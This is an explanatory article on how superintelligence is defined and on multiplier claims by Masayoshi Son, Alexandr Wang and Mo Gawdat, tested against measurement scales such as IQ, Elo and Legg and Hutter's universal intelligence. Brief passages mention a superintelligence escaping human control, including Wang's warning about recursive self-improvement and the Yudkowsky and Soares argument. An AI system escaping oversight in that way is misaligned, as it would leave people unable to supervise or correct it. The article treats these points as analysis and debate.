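# How much smarter than humans could AI become, and when? Intelligence multipliers and superintelligence forecasts

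## What is superintelligence, and in what units could its distance from us be stated?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No system has reached it, and people who expect it disagree about when it will arrive and how far it would surpass us. Public figures often express the distance as a multiplier, saying that AI will be a thousand, ten thousand or even a billion times smarter than humans. Forecasters who model AI progress mostly publish dates and rarely give multipliers. Whether the multipliers and dates agree depends on what each measures and which humans AI is compared with.

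### The lower milestone: AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely in how capable the AI must be. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and notes that many don't specify which tasks count or which people the AI is compared with. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

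Morris and most of the other contributors work at Google DeepMind, and their own proposal ranks AI systems in levels by comparing them with people. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The full list of levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, continues to the 99th percentile and ends with artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms 100% of humans. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, an AI's written English is ranked only against that of adults who read and write English fluently, so the median here is well above the median of the whole population.

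Morris and colleagues also placed the older definitions of AGI on their scale. Most fit the Competent level, but OpenAI's is closer to the 99th percentile. So when two people predict "AGI by 2030", one may mean an AI that matches a typical professional and the other an AI that matches one of the best in the field.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

The oldest definition still in common use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). This compares the machine with the cleverest individual person. Good needed such a standard for his argument. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that met the standard would be better at it than any person, and so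 could build a machine better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with individual people across a wide range of fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all areas, from creative work in science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the version that most people now repeat. As Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* reports, the book uses the word for an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of people in nearly every domain. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. According to the 1998 paper, neither does a company or the scientific community. These groups do things that no individual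 can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, raises the threshold for superintelligence from outperforming the best person to outperforming the best organisation. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's thought experiment, tens of thousands of experts work together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

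The definition fixes the humans' tools at 2010 and their time at ten years because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise keep rising. Without these limits, a group of humans could even match any ASI by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which ASI arrives when a large group of humans can add nothing to what the system does alone. They did not adopt it, partly because the bar might be much higher, since humans who use AI well could keep contributing far into the superhuman range. They also grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall between their two milestones.

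### How the comparison group changes the gap

Some arithmetic on the DeepMind bar shows how much depends on the choice of humans. Read "tens of thousands" as 20,000 experts. Over ten years they put in 200,000 expert-years of work, and the ASI needs one year for the same job. Next to the group, the machine is ten times faster. Next to one expert who somehow worked through all 200,000 years alone, it is 200,000 times faster. The machine and the task are the same in both cases. (The larger figure counts labour, and 20,000 people rarely achieve 20,000 times what one person does, so it would be a mistake to read it as a ratio of intelligence.)

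Popular definitions are often vague on this point. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, refers to AI that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean each human individually or all humans combined. The MIT professor Max Tegmark used the combined meaning when he told a reporter for CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that AI smarter than all 8 billion of us together "would certainly count". He gave this as a clear example and did not say it was the minimum. As a minimum it would be very demanding, since 8 billion people are 400,000 times as many as the 20,000 experts above.

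Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use two terms to avoid the ambiguity. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online companion to their book, defines "smarter-than-human" AI as clearly better overall than the most competent individuals, even if only mildly and with a few exceptions. It reserves "superintelligent" for AI so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

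The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that comparisons must include groups because human intelligence is collective. Scientists, for example, rely on shared methods, peer review and a language refined over thousands of years of social life. On this view, a machine that outscores an individual in an exam has surpassed only a small part of human intelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a bar like DeepMind's to Good's. It gives less support to the article's wider conclusion that AI is unlikely to surpass us, which relies on the claim that AI systems work in isolation. AI agents now work in teams, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

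Since the autumn of 2026, some people have also used the word more loosely, as another name for AI, so a claim that superintelligence has arrived may now refer only to AI in general. President Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and about a month later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX made the same switch on their earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. When Business Today covered the order, the administration had not yet defined the term.

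### Speed, numbers and quality

"Smarter", like "than humans", is ambiguous. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than humans, but it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

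Each form suits different work. Speed helps with long chains of steps in which each step depends on the last, while greater numbers help when a job splits into parts that people can do side by side. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. The guide gives no such figure for quality, because it is not obvious how to multiply quality of intelligence by a factor.

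A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Ten thousand copies of a human-level mind would amount to the staff of a large company, with the same abilities and limits. Both meanings of 10,000 are clear, but they describe very different machines. There is no agreed meaning for a mind of 10,000 times the quality, though quality is probably what most people imagine when they hear "10,000 times smarter".

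Good already recognized that a ratio in one respect, such as speed, does not establish how far a machine's intelligence exceeds ours. He thought computers would probably have a speed advantage over the brain of "say a million", measured by the rate of electrical pulses, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a vast number of things in parallel.

### Four ways to state a gap

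Suppose an AI system translates contracts. It translates fifty times as many pages a day as a professional translator, and its work is better than that of 99 professionals out of 100. It reliably finishes jobs that would take a professional up to a day, but fails to stay coherent on longer ones. Its developers expect that within three years it will handle everything a translation department does. All four statements can be true of the same system, and none can substitute for another.

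Comparing output in pages per day gives a multiple. "Twice as much" is meaningful only for quantities with a true zero, such as pages, hours or dollars. Scales that measure such quantities are called ratio scales.

Beating 99 out of 100 people is a rank. Ranks need no unit of intelligence, only people to compare with, so they can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone. Morris and colleagues put two chess-playing programs, AlphaZero and Stockfish, in their highest level for narrow systems, but that level doesn't show which is stronger or by how much. A related measure, the spread, states how far someone is from the average in units of how much people typically differ. IQ works like this, with 15 points to the unit on most tests.

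Researchers call the length of the longest task an AI system can manage, such as a day-long job, its time horizon. They measure that length by how long a human expert takes, regardless of how long the AI takes. A time horizon also needs a success rate. For example, a time horizon of four hours at 50% means the system completes about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

The three years are a distance in calendar time, the unit forecasters usually use. This unit doesn't measure ability, because a wide gap closing fast can take the same three years as a narrow one closing slowly.

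DeepMind's threshold for ASI uses two of these units. The tenfold saving in time is a multiple, and the decade of work by tens of thousands of people is a task size.

### The forecasters' vocabulary

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would be four orders of magnitude smarter, and one a billion times smarter would be nine.

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the calculation, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. Its growth comes from better hardware, more spending on hardware and more efficient algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute is an input to AI development, and how much ability each tenfold increase adds is an open question.

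A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a milestone, and a careful one gives probabilities for many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2060 has a median of 2032, but also thinks there is a 10% chance that it takes until after 2060. A headline that reads "expert predicts superintelligence in 2032" leaves out that 10% chance. Good's forecast, in organism.earth's collection, was that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. His median was therefore before 2001, and no such machine had been built by then.

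Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and its speed is measured by the time between two stated milestones. This is separate from the timeline, which is how long it takes to reach AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046 has a long timeline and a fast takeoff. Good's argument about machines that design better machines supports a fast takeoff, but by itself it gives no date for the start. The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the milestones chosen. For the same machines, the time from the median human level to DeepMind's ASI is longer than the time from the level of the best individual experts to ASI.

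## Who says AI will be thousands of times smarter, and on what grounds?

The best-known multiplier, 10,000, comes from Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank Group. He has used that number for AI since 2017, though he has changed the unit, the target date and the people he compares AI with. SoftBank stands to gain if investors share his expectations, since it owns most of the chip designer Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It has committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, a 2025 message to shareholders. Alexandr Wang of Meta has written of AI a thousand times smarter than humans, and the former Google executive Mo Gawdat puts the figure at a billion.

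### Son's figures from 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 Son told the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, that computers would pass human intelligence within thirty years. Reports differed on the size of the gap he predicted. According to The Japan Times (2017), he expected a single chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. Total Telecom (2017) gave the same figure and added that he compared it with an average human IQ of 100. But Pressman (2017) wrote that a computer's IQ would be 1,000 times that of the average human.

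Son almost certainly said 10,000. He repeated the score that October in Riyadh, where he put the average person at 100 and a genius at 200 (Liao, 2017, *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years*). IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity'* summarized the Riyadh prediction as AI surpassing human intelligence by over 100 times, which roughly matches 10,000 divided by 100. Pressman's 1,000 is inconsistent with these reports and looks like a mistake. The hundredfold figure is only a ratio of two test scores. IQ has no true zero, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

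By October 2023 Son had switched from IQ scores to multiples of human intelligence. At the SoftBank World conference that month, he said that AGI would arrive within ten years and would be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence, according to the Reuters report in CNN (2023). Slashdot's copy of the report, *SoftBank CEO Says AGI Will Come Within 10 Years* (2023), also includes his prediction that artificial superintelligence would come in twenty years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) dated the tenfold figure to 2030, whereas "within ten years" in the Reuters report would mean by 2033.

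In this talk, Son used "AGI" to mean a machine ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, which is far more capable than the term usually implies. Such a machine would exceed even Max Tegmark's clear example of superintelligence, an AI smarter than all 8 billion people together.

On 21 June 2024 Son gave shareholders a much lower figure for AGI and a much earlier date for ASI. According to the Japanese transcript of the annual meeting, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he said AGI would be one to ten times as smart as a person and expected it within three to five years. ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans and arrive in about ten years. AI News (2024) reported the dates as 2030 and 2035, but in the transcript Son gives only the numbers of years, which imply 2027–2029 and about 2034. His new date for ASI was about nine years earlier than the one he had given less than nine months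 before. He told shareholders that his public estimate of ten years for AGI had been deliberately conservative, but he did not explain the change for ASI.

In a later talk, in Riyadh in October 2024, Son said that ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than a human brain and would exist by 2035, according to the Reuters text in Slashdot's *SoftBank's Son Says Artificial Super Intelligence To Exist By 2035*.

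SoftBank founder Son continued to predict through 2025 that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans. Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead ‘Artificial Super Intelligence’ Revolution With Aggressive Bets* and GMT Eight's *SoftBank sets sights on leading the Artificial Super Intelligence race* (2025) both report the figure from the June shareholder meeting. In August, CNBC's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025) reported that he thought such AI was ten years away. In December, he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul that AI systems "will be 10,000 times smarter than us", RTÉ reported.

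Son (2026) does not say how many times smarter AI will become in his June 2026 message to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*. He writes only that AI will "far surpass human intelligence", and asks readers to think of ASI as intelligence guided by wisdom as well as superior cognitive ability. He does give a numerical goal for the group's finances, which is to increase net assets from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042.

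The written message alone is weak evidence that Son has dropped the multiple, because the 2025 message didn't include one either and he used one at the meeting that same day. Accounts of the 2026 meeting are better evidence that he has at least stopped stressing it. Neither *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire* (Seo, 2026) nor Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*, which quotes him at length, mentions a multiple, though neither reports that he withdrew it.

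### A person, a genius or all of humanity

Son changes the comparison group even within a single passage. In the June 2024 transcript, he says ASI will be about 10,000 times as smart as human intelligence, and then that it will be 10,000 times smarter than any genius. A minute earlier, he had rated an ordinary person as one and a genius as ten. On that scale, an ASI 10,000 times smarter than a genius would be 100,000 times smarter than an ordinary person.

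English-language accounts of the same meeting differ in the same way. Fortune (2024) compares ASI with "even the most intelligent person on the planet". Son's message of that day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), compares it with "human wisdom" in one place and with humans in another.

It matters far more whether Son means one human or all of them. Reuters reported his October 2023 prediction as 10,000 times "human intelligence", which could mean either. *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a school newsletter from Tokyo's Kita ward, quotes parts of the talk at length, and in its account Son compares ASI with the sum of humanity.

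Suppose, just to get a sense of scale, that intelligence adds up across people, so that all of humanity has 8 billion times the intelligence of one person. Then "10,000 times" means 10,000 ordinary people if the comparison is with a person, 100,000 if it is with a genius, and 80 trillion if it is with humanity. The largest reading is 8 billion times the smallest. Son's AGI of October 2023 would be worth 80 billion people on this count, and his ASI of June 2024 at most 100,000. So the lower milestone in the earlier talk lies far above the higher milestone in the later one. (Intelligence does not really add up like this, and Son may not have intended such a calculation. But without some rule for comparing a person with humanity, nobody can say how his two sets of numbers relate.)

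Son has also changed what his multiples mean. In Riyadh in 2017, he said a genius had twice the score of an average person. In the 2023 talk, as Kita City quotes it, he compared a tenfold difference to the one between humans and monkeys, and a 10,000-fold difference to the one between humans and goldfish. Eight months later, in 2024, he used tenfold for the difference between a genius and an ordinary person, and told shareholders that AI between one and ten times human level would not change much.

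The 2024 transcript is the fullest record in Son's own words, so its comparison with a genius is the fairest version to test. In it, Son stressed that he did not mean the equivalent of 10,000 people. In Bostrom's terms, he was predicting a quality superintelligence, the form with no agreed unit of measurement.

### Where the 10,000 comes from

Son told the 2024 meeting that he had chosen the figure of 10,000 himself, because people who talked about ASI hardly ever said how many times smarter than humans it would be, and even Wikipedia had no figure. He added that 100 would also do, since a genius would have no chance against either machine, but 10,000 was closer to what he had in mind.

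This makes the 10,000 a definition, and Son is forecasting when AI will meet it. Since he would settle for 100, his forecast amounts to saying that AI will be far beyond any human by about 2034. His willingness to accept so much less suggests that he didn't calculate the 10,000.

He has nevertheless offered several reasons for expecting a very large gap, the earliest of which was about hardware. In Barcelona in 2017, according to Total Telecom, he predicted that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion. In thirty years, he expected, a processor would have 30 times more. Son called this "the birth of super intelligence", but the reported figures do not support an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average. Even if a transistor contributed as much to intelligence as a neuron, a processor with 30 times as many parts would need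 some further advantage to reach that score.

Son's closest approach to a calculation of the multiple is a comparison with goldfish. He opened the October 2023 talk with a picture of one and asked the audience whether it could learn the letters "abc". According to Kita City's newsletter, he later said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, so within twenty years AI would be as far ahead of people as people now are of goldfish. The newsletter gives no source for the ratio. Combined with Son's 2017 figure for the human brain, it implies that a goldfish has about 3 million neurons. When he used the comparison again in Seoul, RTÉ quoted him as saying only that the difference between the two brains "is 10,000 times", without specifying what he was counting.

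Even if the neuron ratio is right, it gives no reason to expect AI to be as far above us as we are above fish. For that, Son would have to show that AI will have 10,000 times as many neuron-like parts as a human brain, or about 300 trillion on his 2017 figure, and that intelligence rises in proportion to their number. His own talk casts doubt on the second assumption, because he said before giving the ratio that intelligence depends on learning as well as on hardware, which he equated with the number of neurons. If learning matters too, counting neurons is not enough to establish how much smarter one mind is than another. The ratio also compares one goldfish with one person, but according to the newsletter, Son applied it to AI and the whole of humanity.

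Son's goldfish comparison is better understood as an illustration of how helpless people might be beside ASI. He also used it as a sales pitch. According to Fortune's report of the talk, he asked "Do you want to be a goldfish?" as a warning to people who avoid using AI. That version compares them with people who use AI, and it doesn't involve the 10,000 figure.

In 2024 Son said ASI might come about through many AGI systems arising in different places and connecting with one another like the nerve cells of a brain. In a message the same day, he added that these systems would stimulate each other and so speed up their own evolution. He told shareholders that human geniuses had driven progress for 200,000 years by inspiring one another, and that AGI would now take over that role and keep accelerating.

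This argument is more serious than the goldfish comparison. A single neuron cannot do arithmetic or follow a conversation, but a brain can, so connecting many simple parts can produce abilities that none of them has. That would explain why Son expects more than the work of 10,000 people. His claim that AGI systems would improve one another resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. But linking capable minds does not always produce a much greater one. Companies and scientific communities link many human minds, and Bostrom said they are not superintelligences. AI systems might cooperate far better than people do. Even so, to get a multiple from this argument, Son would need to say how many systems he has in mind and how much intelligence each connection adds. He says neither, so the same argument would fit a factor of 50 or of 5 million.

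In a list of questions that SoftBank Group published, one shareholder asked for the logic behind the 10,000 figure. The shareholder pointed out that the answer would depend on the definition, since computers already calculate more than 10,000 times faster than people. Son did not take the question when he answered online questions at the end of the meeting. Neither the transcript nor his 2024, 2025 and 2026 messages to shareholders contain an explanation of how he arrived at the figure.

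Son also applies the number to what ASI would achieve, suggesting in his 2024 message that it could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. This assumes that results improve in proportion to intelligence, which would need its own argument even if the multiple were sound.

### A thousand and a billion

Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used his multiplier for a different purpose. In a post on X on 22 November 2026, which TheWrap quotes at length, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". In his view, AI models are now intelligent enough to greatly surpass humanity in every field, but they still lack specialist know-how, practical connections to the world ("plumbing") and experiments. He thought it likely that AI would vastly outperform the best humans and contribute more to progress than anything else in nearly every field. He did not attach a multiple to any of these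 forecasts.

Wang uses the number hypothetically, in a warning about control. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He did not say that AI would become 1,000 times smarter, give a date for it or explain how anyone would measure it. His argument doesn't depend on that number, because AI only ten times as capable as people might be just as hard to control if they could no longer understand or check what it was doing. Someone who disagreed with Wang would have to show how people could supervise such a system.

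Quoting the 1,000 as a prediction would also miss what Wang wanted to happen. He criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only task is to make it safe, and he urged companies to leave the "default path". This is in some tension with his statement that superintelligence is already arriving. He may think very capable AI is close, but companies can still decide how far to let it improve itself and how much of society to hand over to it.

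Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research division X, predicts in his 2021 book *Scary Smart* that AI will be a billion times smarter than the smartest human by 2049. He compares the gap to the one between Einstein and a fly. He means the forecast as a warning, and wants people to set AI a good example while they can still influence what it learns. He assumes that technology will keep improving exponentially. His number resembles an older calculation by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who compared machines with all human brains combined.

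Gawdat also expects AI to overtake people by 2029. To go from matching human intelligence to being a billion times smarter in the following twenty years, AI would have to double in intelligence about thirty times, or once every eight months. Computing power could in principle double that often, but it is a separate claim that intelligence would double each time too. Gawdat's comparison to a fly, like Son's to a goldfish, helps readers picture a huge gap but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

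The table lists the claims by date. Where a speaker gave only a number of years, the target year is that many years after the talk.

| Speaker | Date said | Multiple | Comparison group | Target year | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | February and October 2017 | IQ of 10,000 (100 times the average score) | Average person | About 2047 | More transistors in a processor than neurons in a brain |
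| Gawdat | 2021 | 1 billion | Smartest human | 2049 | Continued exponential progress in technology |
| Son | October 2023 | 10 (AGI) | All of humanity | 2033 | None reported for the multiple |
| Son | October 2023 | 10,000 (ASI) | "Human intelligence" in Reuters; all of humanity in Kita City | 2043 | Ratio of human to goldfish neurons |
| Son | June 2024 | 1 to 10 (AGI) | Ordinary person | 2027–2029 | None for the multiple |
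| Son | June 2024 | 10,000 (ASI) | Human intelligence, then any genius | About 2034 | His own choice of number; AGI systems linked like brain cells |
| Son | October 2024 | 10,000 (ASI) | A human brain | 2035 | None reported |
| Son | June 2025 | 10,000 (ASI) | Human intelligence | About 2035 | None reported |
| Son | December 2025 | 10,000 (ASI) | "Us" | None reported | Difference between human and goldfish brains |
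| Son | June 2026 | None ("far surpass") | Human intelligence | None | None |
| Wang | November 2026 | 1,000 | Humans, in every field | None | None; a hypothetical about control |

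## Can one mind be 10,000 times as intelligent as another?

The question has no answer on most intelligence scales because they have no true zero, which ratios require. A few measures do allow ratios, and on those "10,000 times" has an exact meaning. But that meaning is something like long odds at chess or needing very little practice time, not the gulf that Son and Gawdat described.

### What a scale needs before "times" means anything

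In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much people can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and any numbers in the same order would work, so a mineral ranked 10 is harder than one ranked 5 but not necessarily twice as hard. An interval scale has equal steps, so differences are also meaningful. Multiples make sense only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. *Levels of Measurement* (Johnston, 2023) illustrates the scales with two cities. New York, with eight million people, is larger than Los Angeles, with four million (ordinal), has four million more people (interval), and is twice as large (ratio).

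One way to test a ratio is to change the units. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are 293 and 283, so the higher temperature is only about 3.5% hotter. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table based on Stevens's work that lists Celsius as an interval scale and Kelvin as a ratio scale. The table lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark.

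The idea of a ratio is much older than Stevens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts that in Euclid's *Elements*, a shorter line measures a longer one when the longer is a whole multiple of it. Anyone can check this by laying copies of the shorter line end to end, but nobody knows how to do the same with quality of intelligence.

### IQ is a rank

IQ began as a ratio. The psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). Under this formula, a ten-year-old with the IQ of 10,000 that Son predicted in 2017 would perform like a normal person aged 1,000. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never worked for adults.

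Modern tests rank people instead. The publisher gives the test to a large sample and sets the scores to follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who beats 84% of people gets 115, and someone who beats 97.7% gets 130. The score is another way of expressing that percentage, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

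As with temperature, percentage comparisons of IQ depend on the units. According to Legg and Hutter, a standard deviation of 15 points is common in the United States but 25 is common in Europe. Someone who scores higher than 97.7% of people therefore has an IQ of 130 on one scale and 150 on the other, which makes the same person "30% above average" or "50% above average".

The table shows how rare various scores would be if the bell curve held all the way out.

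| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | One person in |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 77 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | about 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| 10,000 | 660 | about 10⁹⁴⁵⁹³ |

So the top person among everyone alive would have an IQ near 195. Even that number is extrapolated from the normal curve, because test publishers set their norms on samples of thousands. A score of 200, which Son gave to a "genius", would occur in one person in 77 billion, and that is roughly ten times the number of people now alive.

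A very capable machine could still exist, but IQ could not describe it. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 and one with an IQ of 10,000 would each rank first in any population that could ever exist. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ-style scores for machines partly because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. They also pointed out that the comparison group would keep changing as technology advanced. A machine that scored 100 against one year's AI systems would score lower against the next year's, even if its own performance stayed the same.

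### Odds at games and tests

In chess, a ratio between two players' strengths does have a meaning. The Elo system gives players ratings whose differences predict results. If one player's rating is D points higher, the predicted odds in that player's favour are 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, 800 points gives 100 to 1, and 1,600 points gives 10,000 to 1.

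The odds that one player will beat another are a ratio, but the ratings themselves form an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, was rated about 2,840. The strongest engine, Stockfish, was rated about 3,650 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists. Taken at face value, the 810-point gap means odds of about 106 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. By that measure, an engine would need a rating of about 4,440 to be "10,000 times better" than Carlsen.

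But Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other engines. Games within a pool of players determine only the rating differences inside that pool, so the list's keepers could move every engine up or down by 300 points without contradicting any result. That would put the odds against Carlsen as low as 19 to 1 or as high as about 600 to 1. Hardly anyone wants to play the long series of games between top players and top engines that alone could determine the odds.

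A player 1,600 points below Carlsen has a rating of about 1,240, which is ordinary for a casual club player. By the same arithmetic, Carlsen is already 10,000 times better at chess than that player in the Elo sense, though both have the same kind of brain. People who hear "10,000 times" probably imagine a stranger difference than the one between two human players.

The number also depends on how long a contest lasts. Someone who wins 60% of single games has odds of 1.5 to 1. The same player, with no change in either side's skill, wins a 101-game match about 98% of the time, or odds of about 50 to 1. Games with a lot of luck, like poker, take many more rounds than chess before skill produces long odds, so a multiple measured in one game is a poor guide to the multiple in another.

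Test designers use similar mathematics. In the simplest item response model, the Rasch model, every person has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the odds of a right answer are e^(ability − difficulty). An AI with 10,000 times a person's odds of answering a question correctly would be 9.2 units ahead in ability, because e^9.2 is about 10,000. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an item response model to rate AI systems in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

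How much that lead helps depends on how hard the question is. If the person has an even chance of getting it right, the AI would fail about once in 10,000 attempts. If the person would succeed once in a million attempts, the AI would succeed about once in a hundred. So a mind 10,000 times better than ours in this sense could still fail almost every time at the problems we find hardest. But the improvement would be enormous for routine work, because a job with 10,000 steps can go wrong at any of them.

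### A score over every computable world

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute scale of intelligence that would work for people, dogs and programs. They start from an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. One example is their Two Coins Game, in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that seemingly any game, test or problem fits this framework.

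An agent's score combines its results in all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones.

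The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. People who answer 58 do badly on intelligence tests, and the weights are meant to reward agents, on average, for answering 10.

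*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments as the measure does. The dispute affects any multiplier, because changing the weights can change the ratio between two agents' scores and may even reverse their ranking.

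AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across the environments that are still possible. It explores when the information is likely to lead to more reward later, and stops when it is not. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, because an agent whose initial assumptions happen to fit a particular environment can do better there. But the score is a weighted average over all the environments, and no agent has a higher average than AIXI.

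No score on this scale can exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no reward can exceed 1. AI could therefore be 10,000 times as intelligent as humans only if humans scored below 0.0001. Gawdat's multiplier of a billion would require a human score below one billionth.

Nobody has calculated the human score, but easy environments make it hard to score that low. Suppose the shortest program for one environment is ten bits long, which gives that environment a weight of 1/1,024. A person who collects half of the available reward there gets 1/2,048 from that environment alone. No agent, including AIXI, could then score more than 2,048 times as much as that person. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, random guessing wins a third of the rounds and perfect play wins half, so perfect play scores only one and a half times as much as guessing.

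The scale also has no zero that marks the absence of intelligence in the way that zero metres marks the absence of length. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even a stone would score above zero. Subtracting the stone's score from every other score would fix this, but any multiple would then depend on the choice of a stone as the baseline.

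It is also impossible to compute anyone's exact score, because no computer can find the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. A computer can approach the true value by doing more work, but in general it cannot determine how close it is.

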